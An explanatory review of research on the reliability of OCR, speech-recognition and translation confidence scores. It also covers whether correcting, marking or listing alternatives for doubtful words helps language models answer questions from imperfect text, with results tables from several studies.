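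When a system sends answers below a fixed confidence threshold to a person, lower confidence outside English means that more correct answers are sent, even though the answers the system accepts may also contain more errors. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues found a similar imbalance across English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). When small models passed their least confident answers to larger ones, the share of answers passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages.

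Translating the requests into English first reduced the gap found by Yao and colleagues to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Translation helped less when each language had its own threshold for accepting answers, set to keep errors among accepted answers at 5%. Before translation, coverage on new requests was 17 to 19 points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Translation narrowed this lead for only two of the three models, and English stayed ahead.

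These requests had started in English, so translating them back may have recovered something close to the original wording. Yao and colleagues avoided this with requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, 640 in each language. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini translated them into English, which makes this a real test of translated input:

| Model | Accepted, original | Accepted, translated | Right, original | Right, translated |
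|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 78% | 84% | 89% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 43% | 81% | 70% | 92% |
| Perplexity Decider | 66% | 85% | 81% | 91% |

Accuracy and coverage both rose with translation for all three models. Without translation, gpt-6-luna got 84% of the requests right but could accept only 60%, so at least 24% of all requests went to a person even though the model's answer was right. With translation, this minimum fell to 11%. For these languages, reading English helped the models more than translation errors hurt them.

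Grimbly found a smaller benefit on the African exam questions. He translated them into English with a small version of NLLB-200, a translation model that Meta released in 2022, and tested eight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06. On questions of equal English difficulty, translation closed only about a quarter of the AUROC gap between the African questions and the English originals, reducing it from 0.18 to 0.14.

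The weaker translator and the different task are both likely reasons. An exam question can depend on a single technical term, while a voice request only has to make clear which of 40 things the speaker wants. Grimbly's questions had also been translated from English into an African language and back, and either translation could have introduced errors.

One of the two studies measured confidence as coverage at a threshold, and the other as AUROC. Both results are averages over good and bad translations, but a company that translates documents particularly needs to know about the bad ones. There seem to be no published figures for a model's confidence on mistranslated text alone.

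### Which questions survive translation?

Translation errors may do the most harm on tasks that depend on small details. In the translated test of 25 models, accuracy at identifying a text's topic fell by only 0.1 points, although people had translated all of it. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on recognizing what a speaker wants and on reading comprehension, and by nearly 10 on XNLI, where one small word can decide whether a sentence follows from another. Overconfidence grew by 0.1 points on topic, 2.3 on what a speaker wants, 1.7 on reading comprehension and 5.9 on XNLI. Part of this reflects how well the models read each language, but we would expect translation errors to produce the same order, since a text can lose a good deal of detail and still have the same topic.

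The results on African voice requests therefore don't extend to every question about the same text. The Swahili request for an alarm at "saa mbili asubuhi" is clearly about setting an alarm even if the English translation gives the wrong hour. A model can correctly identify the request with high confidence, but it will set the alarm six hours off if it relies on that translation for the time.

Keeping the original text helps with details such as times, doses and names. A model that reads some Swahili can answer from both versions, and a disagreement would be a reason to check, as it was when two OCR models differed on the pottery catalogue. This won't catch every error, because the model may misread the Swahili in the same way as the translator. A low score from the translator might also flag a mistranslated phrase, if such scores are reliable enough.

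## How far can the upstream system's own confidence be trusted?

OCR software might read an invoice total as 1,850 and give it a score of 0.7. That score can be treated as a 70% chance that the reading matches the page only if about 70% of the words with this score are right. Upstream confidence needs the same two checks as answer confidence, calibration and ranking. The studies that make these checks measure confidence in the text, not a language model's confidence in its answer.

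### Where the scores come from

An OCR engine assigns a probability to each candidate character and computes a word's score from the probabilities of the characters it selects. A low score can expose an error that still reads naturally. In a handwritten letter shown in *Making History Readable*, the software misread "hand" as "fund", a real word, but its score was only 66.79%. Some engines score whole lines instead of words, so one doubtful digit may barely lower the score. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018) trained a separate network to produce the score, partly to catch misread dollar amounts.

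Whisper computes a probability for each token, and its score for a word is the average over the word's tokens. Suppose it splits "metformin" into three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99. The average is 0.83, which hides most of the doubt about the first token. The chance that all three tokens are right is the product of their probabilities, about 0.49.

A translation can have several scores. The translator's token probabilities can be combined into a score for the whole sentence. A quality estimation model, usually a separate program, can take the original and the translation and predict how a person would rate the result. If the translator is a language model, a user can also ask it to rate its confidence in each word.

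A recognizer's built-in language model, which can turn a faint word into a plausible wrong one, also tends to raise the wrong word's score.

### What the scores leave out

A system can only score text that it produced. If a speech recognizer drops the "don't" from a patient's "I don't see that larger circular rash", the remaining words should get high scores because the patient said them, but the sentence is false. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine speech recognizers on 90 English recordings and counted 7,489 dropped words, roughly 18% of all errors based on the average word error rate. These words had no scores, so the evaluation of the scores had to exclude them.

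OCR can lose much more at once. In a test described in *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out an entire right-hand column when transcribing an Estonian dictionary from 1732, and often read entries across the page instead of down. When software reads across two columns, the sentences can be nonsense even though every word is correct and deserves a score near 1. OCR evaluations rarely test for this. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) found that only a few measured structure in addition to character and word error rates.

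Comparing two outputs fills some of these gaps. *Pisets* (2026), a recognition system for lectures and interviews, uses token probabilities as well as disagreement between Whisper and a second recognizer, and between Whisper's transcripts of the original audio and a stretched copy. If one transcript has a "don't" that the other lacks, the comparison shows the difference even though the missing word has no score. A quality estimation model could detect a missing clause in a translation because it has access to the original. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) instead attaches confidence to the words of the original sentence, for people who can't read the translation.

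### OCR engines on receipts and forms

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection*, tested three commercial OCR engines and three open-source ones on receipts, forms and other business documents. They compared each box of text (a word or a longer stretch, depending on the engine) with the correct version, ignoring capitals and spaces. They then flagged boxes as wrong using only the engine's score. On a set of 1,000 scanned receipts, the results were:

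| Engine | Boxes with an error | ECE | F1, flagging by score | F1, flagging every box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.5% | 0.014 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Amazon | 4.6% | 0.017 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Google | 5.8% | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| docTR | 9.4% | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| PaddleOCR | 23.8% | 0.164 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| EasyOCR | 44.2% | 0.155 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors flagged). The last column, calculated from the error rates, is needed because F1 rises when errors are common. EasyOCR has the highest F1, but its scores are only slightly more useful than flagging everything. The scores from Microsoft and Amazon are much more informative, though an F1 of about 0.4 still means many missed errors, false alarms or both. EasyOCR and PaddleOCR look worse partly because they produce longer boxes, which are more likely to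 contain an error.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not very informative when nearly every box is right. On a private set of clean business documents, only 1.2% of Google's boxes had errors, but its ECE was 0.036. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.012 of that, so at least two-thirds of the miscalibration was underconfidence. A user who took Google's scores literally would check too many words, which is inconvenient but fairly safe.

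The scores can also contain information that the text lacks. Hemmer and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find errors from the text alone. On all four sets of documents, BERT did worse than the score from Amazon's engine but better than the score from EasyOCR. One likely reason is that a better engine leaves fewer errors visible in the text, though it also gives BERT fewer examples to learn from. On the receipts, giving BERT Amazon's scores as well as the text raised its F1 from 0.38 to 0.47.

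### Historical pages

On old print, average confidence scores are a useful guide to the quality of a whole text. *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models* (2016) found that, for one early printed book, a mean character confidence of 98% corresponded to an accuracy of between 95.3% and 95.7%, so the scores were slightly but predictably too high. The averages were less stable over short stretches. Lines with only a few characters, such as running heads, had very low averages because one misread character counts for so much.

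Two later studies tested this on a larger scale. KB Lab (2023), part of the national library of the Netherlands, studied ABBYY FineReader's scores on 2,000 historical Dutch newspapers. A measure based on word confidence separated very good texts from very bad ones with 83% accuracy, but it has to be recalculated for each engine setup and supplier. *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition* (Bubula, Baierer and colleagues, 2025) also found word confidence a useful indicator of OCR quality for several engines. The study combined it with hand-corrected samples to assess almost 5 million pages at the Berlin State Library, printed or written between 1456 and 2000.

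These results help a library decide which newspapers to scan again, but a reader who wants one figure from a page needs to know whether that one word is likely to be right. Sarawgi, Garces Arias and Zotter (2025), in *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage*, tested confidence scores for individual tokens on handwritten Old Nepali documents, mostly from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their recognizer had a character error rate of 4.9%. For each token, they divided the probability of the recognizer's second choice by that of its first and flagged the token if the ratio was above 0.034, the threshold that gave the best F1. This caught only about a quarter of the 941 wrong tokens, and 64% of the flags were false alarms.

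The threshold for flagging a token is already very low, yet it missed most of the wrong tokens. In those cases, the recognizer gave the wrong token at least 29 times the probability of the runner-up. When a flag did catch an error, the right token was among the top three choices about half the time (127 of 236 cases), so those alternatives would be worth keeping.

Scores from different documents or settings may not be comparable either. *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition* (2009) pooled the words from ten documents and found that no threshold on the confidence scores Tesseract then produced gave a word accuracy much above 95%. Some thresholds left no errors in one document but failed on others.

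The same problem appears in a more recent study, *Benchmarking OCR Pipelines with Adaptive Enhancement for Multi-Domain Retail Bill Digitization* (2026). Cleaning up photographs of bills lowered Tesseract's character error rate from 25.0% to 18.4%, but its average confidence also fell, from 78% to 69%. Anyone choosing between the original and cleaned-up images by confidence would have picked the originals, which produced more errors. The error rates are approximate because the study used a vote among OCR engines as the correct text.

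### Whisper in noise

The most detailed measurements for speech come from *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, which tested the medium-sized English version of Whisper in 2025. The researchers added speech-shaped noise to 400 sentences at 29 signal-to-noise ratios, from +10 dB down to −18 dB, where the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech. They recorded the probability of every token Whisper chose and whether the token was correct.

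The word error rate began to climb quickly below 0 dB, but calibration deteriorated sharply only somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. In the moderate noise between these points, Whisper makes more mistakes, but its scores fall roughly as much as its accuracy does. Someone who relied on the scores there would at least see that the transcript was getting worse.

The recognizer's confidence becomes unreliable in severe noise. Between −5 and −18 dB, 11.1% of tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7, and below −15 dB the figure was 22.4%. Even a perfectly calibrated recognizer would make some of these errors, since 30% of tokens scored at 0.7 should be wrong. But the ECE below −15 dB was 0.24, so the scores were far from calibrated.

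The researchers removed obvious hallucinations before measuring anything, so the figures exclude much of the invented text that a clinic or an archive would have to deal with, and they make Whisper look better than it is. However, one filter removed text with a low average probability, so users could have identified some of the removed text as suspect from its scores.

### Selective temperature scaling

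The same study tried to repair the scores without changing the transcript. Its starting point is temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less confident. A model computes a raw score z for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by a number T:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together but stay in the same order. Suppose Whisper gives "fifty" a probability of 0.88 and "fifteen" 0.12. With T = 2, these become 0.73 and 0.27. The transcript still reads "fifty", but with a lower confidence score.

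Applying one temperature to everything would also lower the scores of tokens that were fine, so the method tries to pick out the suspicious ones:

1. It collects clues about each token: its probability, the gap to the runner-up, how widely the probability is spread, the top five raw scores, the token's identity and position, and a summary of the first three seconds of sound.
2. A small neural network uses these clues to estimate whether the token is wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7.
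3. If that estimate is 50% or more, another small network chooses a temperature above 1 for the token.
4. The method recalculates the token's probability with that temperature and leaves all other tokens alone.

The researchers trained both networks together, on different recordings with noise between −5 and −18 dB. Training rewarded the networks for spotting confident errors, giving the right token more probability and achieving a low expected calibration error (ECE), with the largest weight on ECE.

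Over that range of noise, the method cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%. A simpler approach, with one fixed temperature for each noise level, only reached 0.082 and 9.0%. The benefit depended heavily on the amount of noise:

| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
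| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Calibration got worse between −5 and +5 dB, and the expected calibration error doubled between −5 and 0 dB. The method can only lower confidence and was trained on severe noise, so it probably gave too many correct tokens low confidence. A service that mostly handles moderately noisy calls could be better off without it.

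The method also did little to separate right tokens from wrong ones. The equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected. Only about 30% of the tokens that the first network flagged were actually confident errors, so the method lowered the scores of many correct tokens along with the wrong ones. On average, the new scores better reflect how bad a noisy transcript is, but they are hardly better for identifying which words are likely to be wrong.

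### Finding the errors in a transcript

Kuhn and colleagues tested how well scores find wrong words in more ordinary recordings, each three minutes long. For every transcript, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1. Six of the nine recognizers did as follows:

| Recognizer | Word error rate | Mean confidence | AUROC | Errors flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 50% | 49% |
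| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 36% | 46% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 56% | 52% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 54% | 48% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 60% | 52% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.68 | 50% | 41% |

Flagging words with low confidence scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. False alarms can be this common even with an AUROC above 0.8, because correct words greatly outnumber wrong ones, and low scores on even a small share of them produce many false alarms. The results would be worse in practice, because choosing the best threshold for a transcript requires already knowing where its errors are.

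More accurate recognizers did not reliably have better confidence scores. IBM's recognizer made more than twice as many errors as AssemblyAI's, but IBM's scores were more useful for finding errors. Google's recognizer made the most errors and had the least informative scores. Its mean confidence was 0.94, but only about three-quarters of its words were right.

As with OCR, the scores worked better for whole transcripts than for single words. For all nine recognizers, transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have more errors, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.88 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A call centre could use the scores to find its worst transcripts, but not to decide whether a particular "fifty" should have been "fifteen".

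Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio once, without replaying it. Participants removed 47% of the word errors with no highlighting, 48% when low scores highlighted about 4% of the words, and 45% when they highlighted 13–21%. The differences were not statistically significant. People did change highlighted words more often when there were few of them, so the highlighting attracted attention, but it didn't lead to a better transcript. Someone with time to replay each doubtful word might benefit more. (Whether such marks help a language model is a separate question.)

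### Scores for translations

Probabilities are harder to interpret in translation because a sentence usually has several good versions. If a translation system divides its probability between "the letter arrived" and "the letter came", neither gets a high score, but both are right. A low probability may therefore reflect a choice between synonyms. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, checked 200 Chinese-to-English translations word by word. They found that 35.8% of the wrong words had high probabilities and 24.9% of the acceptable words had low ones. They tested a small translation system of its time, so these percentages are weak evidence about current language models.

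Quality estimation avoids the problem with synonyms by judging the finished translation. Lu and colleagues compared both kinds of score with professional translators' ratings from a 2020 competition. For Romanian to English, the correlation with the ratings was 0.53 for sentence probability and 0.76 for a trained quality estimation model. For English to German, the figures were 0.18 and 0.27, perhaps because most of those translations were good, which left little variation to predict. These systems are old too, but the trained model did better than probability in all four language pairs.

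A quality estimate rates a translation as a whole, so it isn't the probability that a particular fact survived. A translated letter with one wrong date may deserve a rating of 90 out of 100, and a model that predicts 90 is correct. Someone who wants to know the date would need a different measure, such as how often dates are right in translations with that rating.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested how well a model's stated confidence can locate translation errors at the level of individual words. They used two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, and translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian in which people had marked the errors. In a separate prompt that didn't say whose translation it was, they asked each model for its confidence in five ways, including a list of doubtful passages, a number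 for each word, and a label for each word from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

None of the methods found errors well. The best, word labels from Llama3-70B, had an average F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the better of two measures based on token probabilities and 0.06 for random guessing. Word labels were the worst method for Aya23, with an F1 of 0.10. The models' confidence scores were also coarse. All were multiples of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya23's word scores were multiples of 0.2.

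The confidence scores differed far more in calibration than in error detection. For Llama3-70B, the average ECE was 0.05 for a score based on how widely the probability was spread over possible tokens, 0.09 for word labels and 0.24 for word numbers. Miscalibrated scores were mostly too low, unlike Whisper's in severe noise. The ECE of 0.05 is weak evidence that the score is useful, because a constant score near the average accuracy would have had about the same ECE.

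Stated confidence and token probabilities were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.19. Both are so weak at finding errors that much of the disagreement is probably noise, though they might also catch different errors, in which case it would make sense to use both. Both may work better with newer models. They may also work better for translation into English, which an English-speaking reader of a foreign letter needs but this study didn't test.

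## Does it help to correct the text, or mark its doubtful words, before the model reads it?

Before a language model answers questions about a scanned page or a transcript, the same model or another one can correct the text, or a program can add the upstream scores to show which words are doubtful without changing them. Most tests of either method count errors in the text, some score the model's answers, and hardly any measure its confidence.

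### Correcting scanned text

Piryani and colleagues tried correction on the 513 English questions whose passages people had corrected by hand. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, either corrected the OCR text before answering or answered from the raw text and then corrected its answer:

| What the model worked from | BERTScore | Contains | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corrected by people | 63.99 | 58.09 | 16.76 |
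| Raw OCR text | 58.08 | 46.20 | 9.36 |
| OCR text corrected by Gemma | 59.33 | 43.08 | 12.28 |
| Raw OCR text, answer corrected afterwards | 56.10 | 41.33 | 9.16 |

Correcting the passage raised exact match but lowered Contains, the share of responses that include the correct answer word for word. (All three scores rose according to the paper's text, but not according to its figures.) After correction, 15 more responses were exactly right, but 16 fewer contained the right answer. An exact match normally counts under Contains too, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced wordier responses that were already right. Gemma lost at least 16 answers that it could give from the raw text, perhaps because it had modernized a spelling or guessed at a name when correcting the passage. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they give little reason to think that correction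 helped.

Correcting only the answer made all three scores worse. The corrector has almost no context in a short answer, so it can easily replace a misspelled name with the wrong one.

Correctors have improved a great deal since then. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, had four teams correct 740 pages and passages from old newspapers and books without seeing the images. They measured the share of characters that were wrong, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They also calculated a preference score, the share of texts that a system improved minus the share it made worse:

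| System | Character errors | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |
| National Library of France and Mistral AI | 0.50% | 0.90 |
| British Library | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| University of La Rochelle | 1.76% | 0.36 |

The winning team trained a 24-billion-parameter model further on historical texts and examples of OCR errors, and the model removed more than three-quarters of the errors. An automatic judge flagged 42% of the model's first corrections as suspicious, for example because text was missing or invented, and up to three retries reduced this to 6%. The British Library team did quite well with ordinary models and a detailed prompt.

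The results of the fourth team, from Morocco, show how an average can hide serious damage. On French texts, the team's system had a preference score of 0.60, so it improved far more texts than it harmed, but the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%. The harmed texts must have gained more errors than the others lost.

These texts were cleaner than those in many archives. Ehrmann and colleagues removed documents with a character error rate (CER) above 15%, and the average CER of the test sets ranged from 0.4% to 5.7%. Gains were smallest on the cleanest set, where the best system reduced the error rate from 0.40% to 0.29%. The scoring also does not count some errors that matter for answers, such as changing 1.850 to 1,850, because both become "1 850" before scoring.

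### Do cleaner texts give better answers?

Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, tested both steps on Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. They first measured CER on 94 snippets that they had transcribed by hand. Some of the combinations they tried were:

| OCR engine | Raw CER | GPT-4o | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max |
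|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Document AI | 2.90% | 3.03% | 3.42% | 1.75% | 1.53% |
| Apple Vision | 3.66% | 4.11% | 4.80% | 2.46% | 2.72% |
| Azure | 4.63% | 3.65% | 4.42% | 2.35% | 2.23% |
| Tesseract | 9.34% | 7.97% | 9.09% | 6.34% | 6.48% |
| EasyOCR | 10.88% | 5.09% | 7.63% | 3.41% | 4.13% |

The older GPT-4o and the fairly small Qwen3 32B made the two best OCR outputs worse. The 2026 models improved all five OCR outputs, and the best combination of OCR engine and model reached a character error rate of 1.53%. But correction didn't make up for a poor OCR engine, since EasyOCR's text had more errors after the best correction than Google's uncorrected text.

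Konstantinidis and colleagues then asked 384 questions about 500,000 newspaper segments. They used Apple Vision's text with and without correction by Gemini 3 Flash, which reduced the word error rate (WER) on the snippets from 12.3% to 7.0%. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Across twelve combinations of search method and number of passages, the effect of correction on answer correctness ranged from −1.0 to +2.7 points, on scores of roughly 50 to 67. With the best search method, correction added at least 2 points for every number of passages.

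This is a small gain for removing over 40% of the word errors. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that a language model can often make sense of OCR noise by itself, so correction matters less for answering questions than for preserving a readable archive. As with Gemma, they measured only accuracy, but the effect of correction on confidence matters more if accuracy hardly changes.

### How correction can hide an error

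A corrector can use only the text, so it works best when the context makes the intended word clear. "Cloudincs" in a weather forecast can only be "cloudiness", so correcting it does no harm.

In the Topeka entry "Pbillipnburg S.O", by contrast, the town is clearly Phillipsburg, but the figure could be 3.0, 5.0 or 8.0. If the corrector writes "Phillipsburg 5.0", the answering model receives a clean table and may be 98% confident in an answer that has about a one in three chance of being right. The raw "S.O" would at least have given it a reason to doubt the figure.

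Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) give a real example from speech in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*. The speaker said "pour mayonnaise over all chill and serve". The recognizer wrote the obviously wrong "parme a nays overall", and the language model changed it to "parmesan over all". This cut the sentence's word error rate (WER) from 57% to 29%, but anyone who asks what to put on the dish will now get a confident, wrong answer.

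Correction can therefore reduce the total number of errors while increasing the number of fluent ones. Suppose a text has 100 wrong words, 60 of them visibly wrong and 40 fluent. A corrector repairs 45 of the visible errors, replaces the other 15 with plausible wrong words, and misses the fluent ones. The total falls from 100 to 55, but the number of fluent errors rises from 40 to 55.

We can't tell how often this happens, because studies of correction don't seem to count visible and fluent errors separately. Some do count how many texts correction made worse. Naderi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on correcting transcripts from the smallest Whisper model. It improved 26.4% of sentences and worsened 4.9% on clear recordings, and improved 30.0% and worsened 6.1% on harder ones. Language models rarely write non-words, so most of the new errors were probably fluent.

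Keeping the original text beside the correction would help. Parashar and colleagues recommend that deployed systems mark corrected passages, since a corrector can insert words the speaker never said. An answering model with both versions could at least detect that the corrector had changed "S.O" to "5.0".

### Correcting only the doubtful sentences

A corrector can't damage a sentence it never receives. Naderi and colleagues used Whisper's confidence to decide which sentences to send to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One rule sent a sentence if its average confidence was below 0.95, and another sent it if any word scored below 0.7. The rule based on the lowest word gave these word error rates on clear audiobook recordings:

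| Whisper model | No correction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Sentences sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% | 87% |
| Medium | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% | 64% |
| Large V3 | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% | 53% |

Correction improved the transcripts from the two weaker recognizers and slightly worsened those from the strongest. GPT-4 corrected Tiny's transcripts better than GPT-3.5 did, but it did more damage to Large V3's. The rule based on average confidence gave similar results. Even for Large V3, the filter sent about half of the sentences to the corrector, which could still introduce errors into many correct sentences.

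The filter also depends on scores that miss many errors. If Whisper gives the wrong "fifty" a score of 0.95 and the other words in the sentence score well, the sentence never reaches the corrector. This matters little if the corrector couldn't have repaired the error anyway, but filtering still leaves the most confident fluent errors uncorrected.

### Checking the corrections

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, had the language model itself decide what to correct. Their method has three stages:

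1. The model says whether the sentence contains an error. If it finds none, the sentence stays as it is.
2. The model locates the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one. It repeats this until it has more confidence in the new sentence than in the old one, or runs out of attempts.
3. The model checks that its answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If not, the original sentence stays.

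The stages were essential for DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model. On a set of Mandarin recordings with a CER of 5.06%, asking it to correct the transcripts with a simple prompt raised the CER to 53.10%, mostly because it added text. In English examples of failures with such a prompt, a model refused to answer, repeated one word many times, or continued a passage from a novel with a sentence that wasn't in the recording. The first stage lowered DeepSeek-V2's CER to 8.19%, and the full method lowered it to 4.69%, slightly better than no correction. GPT-4o reached 4.32% with the full method.

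Fang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V2 changed 1,568 sentences, fully correcting 383 and introducing errors into 98 that had been correct, or about one for every four it fixed. The other 1,087 presumably still had errors, though often fewer than before.

The final check can catch a refusal or a missing step, but not a plausible wrong word, because the model has no recording to compare it with. A corrector's confidence that its new sentence is better than the old one has the same weakness as an answer based on a misread word. The corrector may be right that "parmesan" fits the recipe better than "parme a nays" but wrong about what the speaker said.

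### Marking doubtful words

Marking doubtful words gives the answering model information that the text lacks. For example, an invoice might read "1,850 [0.70]" instead of "1,850". If the score is reliable and the model takes it into account, its confidence in the total should fall from 98% to about 70%.

The closest published test comes from Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, with a score after each word. One example was "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", which should become "how many refills". They compared this with a corrector trained on unmarked text, used either on every sentence or only on those with a low-scoring word. The word error rates were:

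| Speech | No correction | Unmarked text | Doubtful sentences only | Marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shared by many speakers | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Individual commands and free speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO, a separate collection | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

The large gains on shared sentences probably come from the training data, which likely included the same sentences read by other people. On TORGO, the unmarked corrector nearly doubled the error rate. Marking doubtful words prevented that damage but was only slightly better than leaving the transcripts alone. In one case, the unmarked corrector changed the correct word "teased" to "asked", while the marked version kept it because the word's score was 0.99.

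Marking doubtful words worked about as well as sending only the doubtful sentences. Hernandez and colleagues report results for the best filtering thresholds they found, and their figures for marking are also among the best from twelve ways of calculating the scores, so the 0.15-point difference on TORGO means little. The way they calculated the scores mattered much more. Whisper's transcripts of TORGO had a word error rate of 8.64%, and after the same corrector had worked on them, the rate ranged from 8.51% to 15.40% depending on the scores used for marking. A model that has learned how to interpret a score of 0.61 from one recognizer may misinterpret the same score from another.

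Two other attempts to mark doubtful words did worse than correction without marks. In one, Naderi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of the low-confidence words in each Whisper Tiny transcript and told it to change only those. The best word error rate was 7.55%, compared with 8.51% before correction and 6.65% when GPT-3.5 could change any word. Whisper had probably given high confidence to too many wrong words, which GPT-3.5 was then told to leave alone.

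In the OCR competition, the La Rochelle team tried marking words that were likely to be wrong, but this version did worse than the team's unmarked one. The team blamed a lack of training data. Another likely reason is that the marks came from a program that had access only to the OCR text. Such a program can flag "cloudincs", which the corrector could detect without the mark, but it has no information about how clearly the figure beside Hugoton was printed.

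### Marking words that aren't there

A word dropped from a transcript has no confidence score, so marking low-scoring words can't show that a "don't" is missing. One of the detectors Peng and colleagues trained for their clarifying questions inserts a tag where speech was probably lost.

The detector found 56% of dropped words on average and rarely raised a false alarm. It found 92% when part of the recording had been cut out but only 24% in echoing rooms. Nobody seems to have tested whether tagging missing words makes a model less confident when it can't ask the speaker, but the tag in "I [missing] see that larger circular rash" would be a good reason for doubt.

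### Showing the alternatives

A word confusion network lines up the recognizer's competing transcripts and lists the possible words at each position, with probabilities that add up to 1. This keeps alternatives that a confidence score alone leaves out. If the model receives only "1,850" with a score of 0.7, it doesn't have the other reading, 1,350.

Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, wrote these networks into prompts for ordinary language models. They separated competing words with a vertical bar, so one question became "how many towel|two|total|tow|tall yards did denver game|gain?" Dropping every word with a probability below 0.3 shortened it to "how many total yards did denver game|gain?" The prompt explained the bars but didn't include the probabilities, and it couldn't show that a word might not have been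 spoken at all.

They tested this on 4,800 spoken questions, mostly misheard in at least one word, each with an error-free passage to answer from. GPT-3.5 answered with or without one worked example in the prompt. Its exact-match scores were:

| Form of the question | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Best of the recognizer's alternative transcripts | not reported | 45.1% |
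| Recognizer's top transcript | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Network with all the words | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| Network without unlikely words | 35.3% | 44.7% |

The second row is a rough upper limit, because Everson and colleagues used the correct text to pick the best transcript. With one example, the shortened network closed most of the gap to that limit in exact match but raised F1 only from 70.2% to 70.5%. The network gave worse results than the plain transcript when there was no example, and with a smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, it did so even with an example.

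The network can reveal errors that read fluently. The recognizer once transcribed "when was his article published" as "one was his article published", and GPT-3.5 answered with what looks like the article's title. Given "one|when", it answered with the year. But the network can also spoil a correct transcript. For "what do these teachers not do?", it added alternatives such as "knocked" for "not" and "due" for "do", and the model answered "knock". The plain transcript worked better when more than about 70% of the words were wrong.

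### Lists of whole transcripts

A simpler option is to give the model a list of several complete transcripts. A list keeps phrases such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" intact, whereas a network allows combinations of words that the recognizer never proposed. But many of the transcripts may differ by only one unimportant word.

*PROGRES* (Tur, Moumen and Ravanelli, 2024) had language models read a list of a speech recognizer's candidate transcripts and write a new one. In one example, the top-ranked transcript was "my knee wants to zoom", but others contained "tickets to zoom" and "tickets to zoe". From these the model produced "my niece wants tickets to zoo", which is missing only "the" before "zoo".

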